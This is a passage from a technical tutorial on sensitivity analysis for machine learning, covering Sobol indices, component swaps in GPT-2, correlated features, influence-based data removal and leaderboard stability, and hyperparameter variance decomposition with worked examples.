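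The forest and the neural network reproduced both the ranking and the relative size of the indices, using a fifteenth of the runs for the largest model. The linear surrogate explained only 26% of that model's variance and got the relative size of its main indices wrong. Since the relation is a theorem, the comparison was a test of the surrogates. Yeste and colleagues measured the surrogates' fit on the training runs alone, arguing that overfitting does no harm here. This is risky because shuffling a column creates inputs that the surrogate has not seen. The agreement with the direct indices shows that overfitting did no harm in these cases, but a team that needs a surrogate will not have direct indices to check against, so it should hold out some runs to test the fit.

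### Swapping parts of a language model

The same formula can rank the internal parts of a network. Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain an attention component, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) treat the 24 components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, as factors. They replace a component's output at the last position of one prompt with its output on a similar prompt, then run the rest of the model. The model's output is the raw score of the correct next word minus that of a wrong one. The swap index is the mean squared change in this output divided by twice the output's variance.

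They also compute the same ratio after setting the component's output to zero. They interpret a swap index above the zero index as a sign that the component carries content, since wrong content does more damage than none. In a test of factual recall with 500 prompt pairs, the swap method ranked the first-layer MLP first of 24, while three standard measures of importance ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th. With the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", one swap moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

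The gap between the two indices is weaker evidence than it looks. In g, replacing x2 with another random draw gives a mean squared change of 8, while replacing it with zero gives 4. Any component that only adds a term averaging zero will show the same ratio of 2, because a random replacement involves two random values and a zero replacement involves only one. The measured ratio was 2.31. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the component's average output in place of zero and again found a positive gap, but an additive component always produces a positive gap when the random replacements are drawn at random.

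The controlled swaps are more convincing. When the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (the kind of fact asked for), the swap index of the first MLP was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. For the attention component in layer 9, sharing the subject cut the index from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation had little effect. The first MLP seems to carry information about the relation, and the later component information about the subject. But the first MLP may simply be responding to the last word, since it receives little other information and prompts about different relations often end in different words.

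The ranking also had some practical value. When only the top two components were kept and the other 22 were set to zero, the model still answered 70.0% of questions correctly, compared with 57.4% when the two components ranked highest by deletion were kept instead. But the roles do not carry over to other tasks. In a task that required identifying the right person in a sentence, deleting the first MLP did more damage than swapping it. In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading component for factual recall was the first layer's attention instead of its MLP.

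Neither number is strictly a Sobol index, because zero is not a random draw and the components depend on one another, since each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues discard any component whose index exceeds 1, which is impossible for a true share. This catches some invalid swaps, but an index below 1 can be just as wrong.

### What correlation breaks

One problem with applying Sobol indices to correlated features is that the output variance no longer divides uniquely among them. Suppose y = x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of y is 3.6. Since x2 can be written as 0.8·x1 plus an independent remainder r with variance 0.36, y also equals 1.8·x1 + r, which attributes 3.24 of the 3.6, or 90%, to x1. Writing x1 in terms of x2 instead attributes 90% to x2. Because the two features share information, the data don't determine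 how much of the variance to attribute to each.

Measures that agree under independence now give different answers for x1:

| Measure for x1 | No correlation | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total-order index | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared change after shuffling, divided by 2V | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Shapley effect | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first-order index is high because knowing x1 also reveals most of x2. The total-order index is low because little uncertainty remains about x1 once x2 is known. The usual rule of dropping factors with a low total-order index is dangerous here, because both features have a total-order index of 0.10 and fixing both would remove all of the output variance.

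The second problem is that sampling features independently can produce impossible inputs. One of the river models in the hydrology test requires its second soil layer to be thicker than its first. If the two thicknesses vary independently over their published ranges, about 22% of the combinations break this rule and the model fails. A neural network would return a valid-looking number for such an input, and the analyst would include it in the average. Permutation importance has the same defect, because shuffling a column can also create impossible inputs.

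### Remedies and their costs

Sometimes the analyst can choose independent factors. Yeste and colleagues varied the first layer's thickness and the difference between the two layers, which removed the impossible combinations. The index then describes the difference, not the second layer's thickness.

Grouping treats correlated features as one factor, as the grid does with neighbouring pixels. The analyst draws a house's floor area and number of rooms together from the same real record, so every pair is realistic. Grouping also reduces the number of runs: with N = 1,024, a Sobol analysis of 20 features needs 22,528 runs, but only 7,168 if the features are put into five groups. However, the analysis cannot separate the effects of features within a group, and the groups must be close to independent.

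Shapley effects, which Art Owen proposed in 2014, divide the shared variance among the features. The analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition increases the explained variance, and averages each feature's increases over all orders. In the example, x1 explains 90% if it comes first and adds 10% if it comes second, so its effect is the average, 0.5. The effects are never negative and add up to 1, whether or not the features are correlated.

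However, a feature that the model does not use can receive a large share. Suppose the output is x1 alone, and x2 still has a correlation of 0.8 with it. If x2 comes first, it explains 64% of the variance, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32. That is a sensible answer for someone asking what a postcode reveals about a credit score, but the wrong one for an auditor asking whether the model uses the postcode. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million subsets. Sampling random orders avoids going through them all, but each step still needs realistic draws of the unknown features given the known ones. The analyst has to estimate that conditional distribution, and any error in the estimate affects the Shapley effects.

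A third option is to work from existing data. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) covers cases such as clinical registries, where nobody can query the real system at chosen inputs. The method fits a model to half of the data, then uses the other half to compute a partial dependence curve for feature i at about 100 values. It estimates the first-order index as the variance of that curve divided by the variance of the predictions.

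A standard test function has true first-order Sobol indices of 0.314, 0.442 and 0. The estimates from a neural network trained on 1,000 examples were 0.324, 0.464 and 0.001. Those from a random forest were 0.432, 0.380 and 0.010, which reverses the top two inputs, although Vannucci reports that all three types of model ranked the inputs correctly.

This removes the need to query the system, but correlated features are still a problem. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the right value only for independent inputs. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value in every row, which creates impossible combinations, as shuffling does. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the method's target is 0.28, while the first-order index is 0.90. With a correlation of −0.8, the target is 2.5, which is too large to be a share of the variance. Sorting real rows into bins by x1,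 as described in the section on computing the indices, would estimate the correct value of 0.90 in the first case because it leaves every row unchanged.

A feature's estimated importance also depends on the type of model fitted. In health-survey data on 4,178 people, age's share of the variation in predicted blood pressure was 0.64 with a random forest, 0.57 with a neural network and 0.40 with boosted trees. Each figure varied by only 0.03 to 0.04 between random splits of the data, so repeating the analysis with only one type of model would have given a false sense of precision.

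Vannucci adds a second index, computed by retraining the model on random subsets of the features, that measures how much the prediction error depends on whether a given feature is available. With random forests, sleep ranked last of eight features by SHAP but fourth by this index, though its value was only 0.017, compared with 0.893 for age. With boosted trees, sleep ranked last on both measures.

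### Direction, causation and the worst case

Sobol indices have no sign, because variance is the same whether a feature raises the output or lowers it. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the region containing the cat can have a high index for "dog" because hiding the cat raises the dog score. Fel and colleagues therefore gave each index the sign of the change in score when that region alone is hidden. They measured how often the highest-ranked pixel fell inside a box around the right object. On one collection of photographs, adding the sign raised this rate from 87.7% to 89.8% for one network and lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% for another. A single sign cannot describe a factor such as x3 in g, which raises the output when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative. A plot of predictions against such a feature, at several values of the feature it interacts with, is more informative.

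A feature can have a low index and still affect the response in the real world. In one of Vannucci's simulations, six variables each influence a seventh, which alone determines the response. Raising any of the six by 1 raises the response by 2.1 on average, yet all six have estimated indices of 0.005 or less, because they add nothing to the prediction once the model includes the seventh. A hospital that chose treatments using indices like these would therefore overlook effective ones.

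A factor with a low index can also still change the output by a large amount. Suppose a model's output is x1, a standard normal variable, plus 100 for the one input in a million where x2 takes a particular value. The jump is 100 times the standard deviation of x1, but it adds only 0.01 to the variance, so x2 has an index of about 1%. An analysis with 1,024 rows would almost certainly miss the jump and estimate the index of x2 as exactly zero. Finding the jump takes a worst-case search, and even a gradient attack would fail if the output is flat everywhere else in x2.

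## Removing and resampling data

A result depends on the data in two ways. Another random sample of the same size might have given a different answer, and removing a small, deliberately chosen part of the existing sample might overturn the result.

Suppose people compare responses from two language models, A and B, and prefer A's in 50,500 of 100,000 comparisons. A's share is 50.5% with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, which puts it 3.2 standard errors above a tie, so another random sample would almost certainly put A ahead too. But removing 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the data, puts B ahead by 49,500 wins to 49,499.

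### Random resampling

The bootstrap, used earlier to compute intervals for Sobol indices, also estimates how much A's share would vary between random samples. When the analyst resamples the 100,000 comparisons with replacement, A stays ahead in about 99.9% of the resamples. If each person cast many votes, the analyst should resample people instead of votes, because votes from the same person tend to agree and the ordinary bootstrap would understate the variation.

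Cross-validation varies both the training set and the test set, whereas resampling the test set alone does not show how the result depends on the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their rows, so the spread of the ten scores is only a rough guide to how much performance would vary if the model were trained on new data.

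A third method deletes a random subset of the data and recomputes the result. For an average, deleting a random share α of the data gives recomputed values with a spread of about √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors. Deleting half the data gives a spread of one standard error, while deleting 1% gives about a tenth of one. A lead of 0.3 standard errors would survive about 99.9% of random 1% deletions, so surviving them is very weak evidence that a lead is real.

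### Finding the most influential points

Trying every small subset is impractical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that removing every possible set of four points from a data set of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Their approximation needs one ordinary analysis and one extra run to check the answer:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1. Setting a weight to 0 removes the point.
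2. Compute the derivative of the result with respect to each weight. This is the point's influence score, and removing the point changes the result by about minus the score.
3. Sort the scores and select the points whose removal would move the result furthest towards the opposite conclusion.
4. Add up the predicted changes until they overturn the result or the number of points reaches a limit, such as 1% of the data.
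5. Remove the selected points and refit.

For A's share of wins, p, each of A's wins has an influence score of (1 − p)/N, where N is the number of comparisons. In the example, the score is 0.00000495. The share must fall by 0.005 to reach a tie, which the approximation predicts would take 1,011 removals. In fact, removing only 1,001 wins puts B ahead, because each removal also shrinks the total, so the next one counts for slightly more.

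Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The scores predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate to 0.40, and refitting the model without it gave 0.4. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars. The single household was an extreme case, since removing it also cut the standard error to 3.19. But the same sensitivity can occur in data without outliers, and trimming outliers did not always reduce it in their other examples. Some of the economic results they tested still held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

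### Why more data does not help

With 10 million comparisons and the same 50.5% share, A's lead would be 32 standard errors, yet removing about 1% of the data would still reverse it. The reason is that the two tests compare the same ratio with different limits. Let Δ be the change that would overturn the result, and let σ be its standard error multiplied by √N. Then

- random sampling could plausibly explain the result if Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√N
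- removing a share α of the data can overturn it, according to the approximation, if Δ/σ ≤ T_α.

T_α depends on the distribution of the influence scores and approaches a constant as N grows, while 1.96/√N shrinks towards zero. In the example, Δ/σ is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. This is above the random-sampling limit of 0.006, so the lead is statistically significant. But T_α for 1% is 0.0099, so the lead is about the largest that removing 1% of the data can reverse. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, T_α for 1% is 0.027, and with more than about 5,400 data points, the worst-case removal of 1% can move a result by more than its 95% margin of error.

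### When the approximation fails

The refit in step 5 rules out false alarms by confirming that the conclusion changes. But the search can miss a subset that would overturn the result. The approximation is linear around the full data set, so it is most accurate when little data is removed. In a simulated regression, Broderick and colleagues found that it worked very well for removals of up to about 2.5% of the data.

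Using influence scores to approximate the effect of removing data can fail even when very little data is removed. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found such failures in linear regression with just one input. One cause is a point so far from the rest that it pulls the fitted line close to itself, which makes both its error and its influence score small. Another is masking, where two unusual points each hide the effect of the other.

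Suppose 1,000 points lie exactly on the line y = −x, with x equal to 1 or −1, and two more points are both at x = 100, y = 100. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.90. Removing one of the distant points lowers the slope only to 0.82, but removing both changes it to −1.

| Method | Slope after removing both distant points |
|---|---|
| Add the two influence scores | 0.81 |
| Add the exact effects of removing each point alone | 0.73 |
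| Remove one point, refit, then remove the next | −1 |

The last method, a greedy search, was the only one that passed every test by Huang and colleagues. It is fast for ordinary regression but can take many refits for other models. A precaution that takes less computation is to refit without the selected points even when the approximation predicts no reversal. That would work here because the two distant points have the highest scores, but it fails if the approximation selects the wrong points.

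### Rankings of language models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score θ_i and sets

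P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and fitting finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely. A tie counts as one win and one loss. To test the top position, the procedure compares the leader with each rival, starting with the closest. For each pair, it computes every vote's influence on the difference between their scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. With about 50,000 votes, this takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

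| Data | Judge | Results removed to change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
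| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The refit confirmed the change of leader in all nine cases. On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were preview versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. GPT-5.1 compared the responses and rated the GPT-4 version's response as the one a typical user would have preferred.

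The 0.003% figure mostly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times, the leader stayed first in only 77 trials. Such deletions typically shift the gap between two models by a tenth of a standard error, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, and a bootstrap would have put the second model ahead nearly half the time. In the other eight data sets the leader stayed first after every random deletion, but a lead of just 0.3 standard errors would usually be enough for that.

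WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, is a better example of a clear result that removing a small subset of the data can overturn. One model led alone in a ranking that treats models with overlapping bootstrap intervals as tied. Removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, ended its sole lead.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be larger. The gap mattered in Chatbot Arena, where changing the leader required removing 2 votes at first, but 38 after they had excluded every vote involving the second-placed model. The basketball ranking is similarly fragile, which also suggests that close competition is a large part of the explanation.

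### Adding and reversing votes, and removing a model

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the test to adding votes and reversing their outcomes. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so in the opening example 501 reversals have the same effect as 1,001 removals. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed the leader with 3 reversals, 5 removals or 9 additions.

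Their removal counts are higher than those in the table above for several data sets, including 179 instead of 18 for WebDev Arena. Either their search missed smaller subsets or the two teams fitted the rankings differently. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of removals needed.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, under which a lower-ranked model overtakes another only if its whole confidence interval ends up above the other's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. The overall Chatbot Arena ranking was also much more stable than its top position. Thirty well-chosen reversals lowered Kendall's τ to about 0.985, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

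Removing a model entirely has a larger effect. A model's score depends on its results against every opponent, so a third model can determine the order of two others. For example, if A and B each win half of their direct comparisons, but A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 60%, A ranks first, but A and B tie if C is removed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each data set, along with all its comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, this deleted 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. On MT-bench, it deleted 30% of the votes and changed no other model's rank. A leaderboard that retires old models should therefore publish the ranking with and without them, because readers may otherwise mistake the effect of a retirement for a change in quality.

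### Would anyone remove exactly those points?

It is practically impossible to lose 1,001 votes by chance and have all of them favour A. For someone who wants to know only whether another random sample would give the same answer, the bootstrap is the right test, and sensitivity to removing a deliberately chosen 1% of the data is no reason to doubt the result.

Broderick and colleagues reply that data rarely go missing at random and that a study's sample always differs somewhat from the population to which people apply its results. A realistic difference usually has to be larger than the worst-case one to overturn a result, but it can still be modest. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 votes come from programmers, who prefer A to B by 60% to 40%. A leaderboard that attracted no programmers would show a tie, with 47,500 wins each, even though nobody had selected votes by their outcome.

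After finding an influential subset, the analyst therefore looks for what its members have in common. If they come from one clinic, one week or one group of voters, the analyst can test that group directly, for example by reweighting the data to a population with fewer such cases. If they share nothing, the result is still less secure for a slightly different population, but there is no specific weakness to investigate. Broderick and colleagues recommend claiming less generality for fragile results rather than discarding them.

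### Retraining without part of the data

An analyst can test a model's sensitivity to its training data by removing a subset, such as all records from one hospital, retraining with the same hyperparameters and counting the predictions that change on a fixed test set. This test needs two controls. Retraining on the full data with new random seeds shows how many predictions change without any removal, and removing a random subset of the same size shows the effect of having less data. If new seeds change 4% of predictions, removing a random subset changes 5% and removing the hospital's records changes 12%, removing those records probably has an effect beyond that of having less data.

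Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the outcome. *MAGIC* (2025) defines this task, called predictive data attribution, as finding an explicit function from the choice of training data to the output of the retrained model. Influence scores are one such function. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and measure how the average output changes when an example is included. This method gives high-quality scores but requires too much computation for all but simple tasks.

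The theory behind influence scores fits neural networks poorly. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the derivative used to compute them is well defined only under assumptions that networks usually violate, partly because developers rarely train networks until the loss stops falling. The standard corrections make the calculation possible, but the corrected scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining.

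*MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks influence scores against retraining and finds that their validity depends on the training recipe. The scores track an example's effect through each training step, but they cover only a chosen stretch of training because the calculation overflows over a full run. The retraining checks restart from a saved point and keep the same data order, so even a perfect match between the scores and the retraining results would show only how removing an example affects that run. A run with a new seed might respond differently.

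A method can accurately predict the effect of removing random subsets and still miss a harmful combination of points, as with the two distant points in the regression. For a large network, influence scores are best used to choose which subsets to test, and a claim that removing some data changes the model's behaviour should be based on retraining without it.

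## Varying hyperparameters and random seeds

In a hyperparameter study, each data point requires a full training run. With seven hyperparameters and N = 1,024, the standard Sobol scheme takes 9,216 runs. At six hours each, these runs would take more than six years on one machine. The studies below used between 30 and 3,000 runs and trained each combination of settings only once.

Unlike a typical simulation, training gives a different accuracy when the random seed changes, which distorts Sobol indices computed directly from training runs. Jansen's total-order formula compares runs that differ in one setting, and if their seeds differ too, the squared differences include the seed variance. If seeds account for 10% of the total variance, a setting with no effect gets a total-order index of 0.10. Using one seed throughout makes the results repeatable but specific to that seed.

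### Functional ANOVA

In 2014 Frank Hutter and colleagues applied functional ANOVA, another name for Hoeffding's decomposition, to hyperparameters. The method can use runs left over from an earlier search for good settings:

1. List the settings and the performance of every finished run.
2. Fit a surrogate, usually a random forest, that predicts performance from the settings.
3. Compute the surrogate's partial dependence curve for one setting, averaging its predictions over all values of the other settings.
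4. Divide the variance of these averages by the total variance of the surrogate. The result is the setting's share.
5. Do the same for pairs of settings, and subtract the separate effects to get the interactions.

A random forest makes step 3 easy because each of its trees divides the settings into boxes and predicts one number for each box. The average depends only on those numbers and the sizes of the boxes. Suppose one tree predicts accuracy from the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) and splits both ranges in half.

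| | Low weight decay | High weight decay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| High learning rate | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 85% | 75% | 80% |

The four predictions have a variance of 150. The row averages, 90 and 70, have a variance of 100, so the learning rate accounts for 67% of the total. The column averages have a variance of 25, so weight decay accounts for 17%. The remaining 25, another 17%, comes from the interaction between the two.

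Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025) object in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* that functional ANOVA assumes an additive model and doesn't show in which direction to move a setting. The first objection is wrong, because the method gives interactions their own share. The shares don't show the direction, as the second objection says, but the averages from step 3 do. In the table, lower values of both settings are better.

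A more serious weakness is that the surrogate's errors carry over to the shares, as they do to Sobol indices. For example, if the surrogate fits seed noise, the noise usually appears as interactions. Runs from a search need particular care because they cluster around good settings, while step 3 weights the whole range equally.

### Settings that exist only for some choices

Someone tuning a model often wants to know what separates the best runs from the merely good ones, and runs that failed completely are little help with that. PED-ANOVA, a method from 2023, compares how often each value of a setting occurs in a small group of top runs and in a larger one. If the groups contain shares γ′ and γ of all runs, and a value x has frequency p′(x) in the small group and p(x) in the large one, the setting's score is

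v = (γ′/γ)² · Σ (p′(x)/p(x) − 1)² · p(x).

If a setting is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a search includes 100 runs, each using either a neural network or a tree-based model. The top 40 contain 20 of each, and the top 10 contain 8 neural networks and 2 tree-based models. Then γ′/γ is 0.25, the sum is 0.6² × 0.5 + 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.36, and the score for the type of model is 0.25² × 0.36 = 0.0225.

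A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. Of the networks in the top 40, 40% are also in the top 10, compared with 10% of the tree-based models, and the variance of these two rates is 0.15² = 0.0225. The score therefore measures how much a setting helps to predict which good runs are among the best. PED-ANOVA divides each setting's score by the sum of all the settings' scores to get its importance. The importances always add up to 100%, even when interactions matter a great deal, because interactions get no score.

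The method gives misleading scores when a setting exists only for certain choices of another, as the number of layers exists only for neural networks. Suppose half of the 20 networks have two layers and half have four, and each half has four runs in the top 10, so the number of layers makes no difference. If the analyst treats "no layers" as a third value for the tree-based models, the three top-10 rates are 40%, 40% and 10%, and the number of layers scores 0.0225, the same as the type of model.

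*Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) proves that the ordinary score of such a conditional setting is never lower than that of the setting that controls it, so this error is systematic. The paper uses the law of total variance to split the score into differences between types of model and differences within each type, and keeps only the second part. In the example, the number of layers then scores zero. If seven of the eight best networks had four layers, the rates among networks would be 70% and 10%, with a variance of 0.09. Networks make up half of the top 40, so the score would be half of that, 0.045.

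With this weighting, a setting can score low because it is rarely active. If only a twentieth of the good runs used networks, the same difference in rates would score 0.0045. A team that has already decided to use a network would do better to analyse the network runs alone. Conditional PED-ANOVA is more useful before that decision. It also improves on the default importance scores in Optuna, a widely used search program, which leave out conditional settings.

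### Separating settings from seeds

A hyperparameter can account for a large share of the variance even when the evidence that it matters is weak. This can happen, for example, when a team trains a model at three learning rates with three seeds each.

| Learning rate | Accuracy with each seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89, 90, 91 | 90 |
| 0.003 | 90, 91, 92 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 88, 89, 90 | 89 |

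The overall mean is 90. The sum of squares between learning rates is 3 × (0² + 1² + 1²) = 6, and the sum of squares between seeds at the same learning rate is 3 × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 6. The learning rate therefore accounts for 6/12, or half, of the variance.

The F test compares the two sources after dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. The three means have 2 degrees of freedom and the nine runs have 6 left over, so F = (6/2)/(6/6) = 3 and p = 0.125. If the learning rate had no effect, seeds alone would produce differences at least this large in one experiment out of eight.

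Seeds inflate the learning rate's share of the variance because a mean of three runs is noisy. Even if the learning rate had no effect, its share would average 25% in this design. The correction subtracts the variance between means that seeds would cause. The variance between the three means is 2/3, and seeds would contribute 2/9, which leaves 4/9. With a seed variance of 1, the corrected share is 0.44/1.44, or 31%.

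More seeds strengthen the evidence that the learning rate matters, but they don't necessarily raise its share of the variance. With five seeds per learning rate and the same means and seed variance, the uncorrected share falls to 45%, while F rises to 5 and p falls to 0.026. With one seed per learning rate, the team could not estimate the seed variance, so it could not run the test.

A few seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three seeds, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. When runs take a lot of compute, the analyst can repeat several settings two or three times each and pool the variances, as the F test does. Pooling assumes that the seed variance is similar at every setting, which is often false near settings where training fails.

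### Large interactions in two studies

In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) studied networks that learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so each prediction comes with an uncertainty estimate. They trained small networks on two artificial data sets with two training objectives. For each of the four set-ups, they chose 750 combinations of seven hyperparameters, spread evenly over their ranges, and fitted a surrogate based on Gaussian processes.

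The learning rate, which varied a thousandfold, was the most important setting in every set-up. With the more common objective and the simpler data set, its first-order index for prediction error was 0.23 and its total-order index was 0.69. The other six settings had first-order indices of at most 0.09 but total-order indices of 0.26 to 0.42. Across all set-ups and both performance measures, the seven first-order indices added up to between 0.18 and 0.49, so interactions accounted for at least half of the surrogate's variance.

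The sum of the total-order indices is the average number of settings involved in each part of the variance. It reaches 5.1 out of 7 in one set-up. A value this high could arise because runs fail only when several settings are wrong together, or because the surrogate fitted seed noise. The indices can't distinguish these explanations, because Koermer and Klein trained each combination of settings once and their software leaves noise out of the total variance. The finding that the learning rate is important is more secure than the size of the interactions, since it holds in all four set-ups.

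Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) found in *Mix, Don't Tune* that interactions grew with model size. They trained language models on a small collection of Arabic text mixed with English, using a grid of five learning rates, five weight decay values and seven limits on how often the Arabic text could repeat. These limits determine the ratio of Arabic to English. The table shows each source's share of the variance in the models' loss on new Arabic text.

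| Source | 380 million parameters | 600 million | 1.43 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language mix | 30.2% | 41.1% | 0.9% |
| Learning rate | 53.8% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Weight decay | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Interactions between two settings | 14.9% | 29.3% | 49.5% |
| Residual | 1.1% | 1.8% | 38.6% |

With one run per combination, the residual mixes the three-way interaction with seed noise. At the largest size, it fell from 39% to about 4% when Jeha and colleagues removed five outlying combinations of learning rate and weight decay out of 25. Most of it therefore comes from a few combinations that fail badly with some language mixes. (Their methods appendix gives the residual as below 7% at every size, which contradicts their own table.)

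The 0.9% for the language mix is also doubtful. Treating learning rate and weight decay as one combined factor raised the mix's share of the variance to 19% on the same grid. The two figures would be identical if the grid included every combination, so some runs are probably missing.

### What missing runs do to the shares

The effect of missing runs is easier to trace in a study from particle physics. Baruah, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *This is SParTA*, trained networks to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles in a collider, came from a quark or a gluon. They varied four settings:

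- the depth, which was 2, 4 or 6 blocks of layers
- the embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each particle (40, 60 or 80)
- the number of high-momentum particles that the network compares in pairs (60 or 80)
- the width of one type of layer, which was 3 or 4 times the embedding size

This makes 36 combinations, but they trained only 30. They left out the six that have an embedding size of 80 and compare 60 particles.

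Baruah and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which ranged from 91.27% to 91.86%. Depth accounted for 44.4% of its variance, the number of compared particles for 12.5%, embedding size for 11% and layer width for 4.4%. When they applied the same calculation to the number of parameters in each network, the number of compared particles accounted for 6.6% of the variance, even though it adds no parameters. They point out that the missing runs cause this. The networks that compare 80 particles include the widest ones and average 296,000 parameters, while those that compare 60 average 208,000.

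The same imbalance affects the shares for AUROC. Leaving out the embedding size of 80 gives a complete grid of 24 runs, and readers can recalculate the shares for that grid from the published results.

| Setting | Share, 30 runs | Share, complete grid of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 44% | 44% |
| Number of compared particles | 12.5% | 23% |
| Embedding size | 11% | 17% |
| Layer width | 4.4% | 1% |

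Depth keeps its share because the missing runs are spread equally over the three depths. The share for compared particles nearly doubles. Comparing 80 particles instead of 60 raised AUROC by an average of 0.12 points between networks that differ only in this setting. In the incomplete grid, the two group averages differ by only 0.10, because the widest networks performed slightly worse than the other networks that compare 80 particles. The complete grid also covers a narrower range of embedding sizes, so missing runs don't explain the whole change. An analyst who can't fill the gaps should report matched comparisons like these, as Baruah and colleagues did.

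Seed noise probably does not explain the effect of depth. After further tuning, ten trainings of the final network had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, compared with 0.14 for the 30 runs in the scan. If the scan had the same seed noise, seeds would account for about 5% of its variance.

### Wide ranges and the chosen setting

Depth's 44% share comes from the shallowest networks. Going from two blocks to four raised AUROC by 0.20 points on average, while going from four to six changed it by −0.01. Without the two-block networks, the complete grid has 16 runs, depth's share falls to 1%, and the number of compared particles accounts for 44%. Both results are correct for their ranges, but a team that has already settled on four blocks should use the one that excludes two-block networks.

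Adding poor values can also change the ranking. In the earlier table for learning rate and weight decay, half of the learning-rate range gave poor results. If nine tenths of it did, the learning rate's share would fall from 67% to 29% and weight decay's would rise from 17% to 64%, even though the model would be the same and changing the weight decay at a low learning rate would still have no effect.

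Jeha and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the better combinations of learning rate and weight decay. At 1.43 billion parameters, the language mix accounted for 87% of the variance among combinations whose average loss was within 12% of the best. Raising the limit to 14% added only two combinations but reduced the mix's share to 52%. This analysis supports their advice to tune the mix first, but it requires training the whole grid, which a team would normally want to avoid.

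They also analysed small regions around two combinations at this size. Around the best combination, the mix accounted for 89% of the variance. The other combination came from tuning the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and rescaling its settings with a standard rule for wider networks. Around that one, the mix accounted for only 24%, learning rate and weight decay for 18%, and the residual for about half.

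The rescaled settings, with the best mix for each, gave a loss only 0.5% above that of the best settings found, despite the high shares for learning rate and weight decay. A share is a fraction of the total variance, so it can be large even when that variance is tiny. Before a model is deployed, it is more useful to change each setting by a plausible amount, such as halving and doubling the learning rate, train several seeds at each value, and report the change in accuracy in percentage points.

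### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If two credit models each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, they can disagree on up to 200. If the models differ only in their random seed, whether one of those applicants falls below the decision threshold depends on chance.

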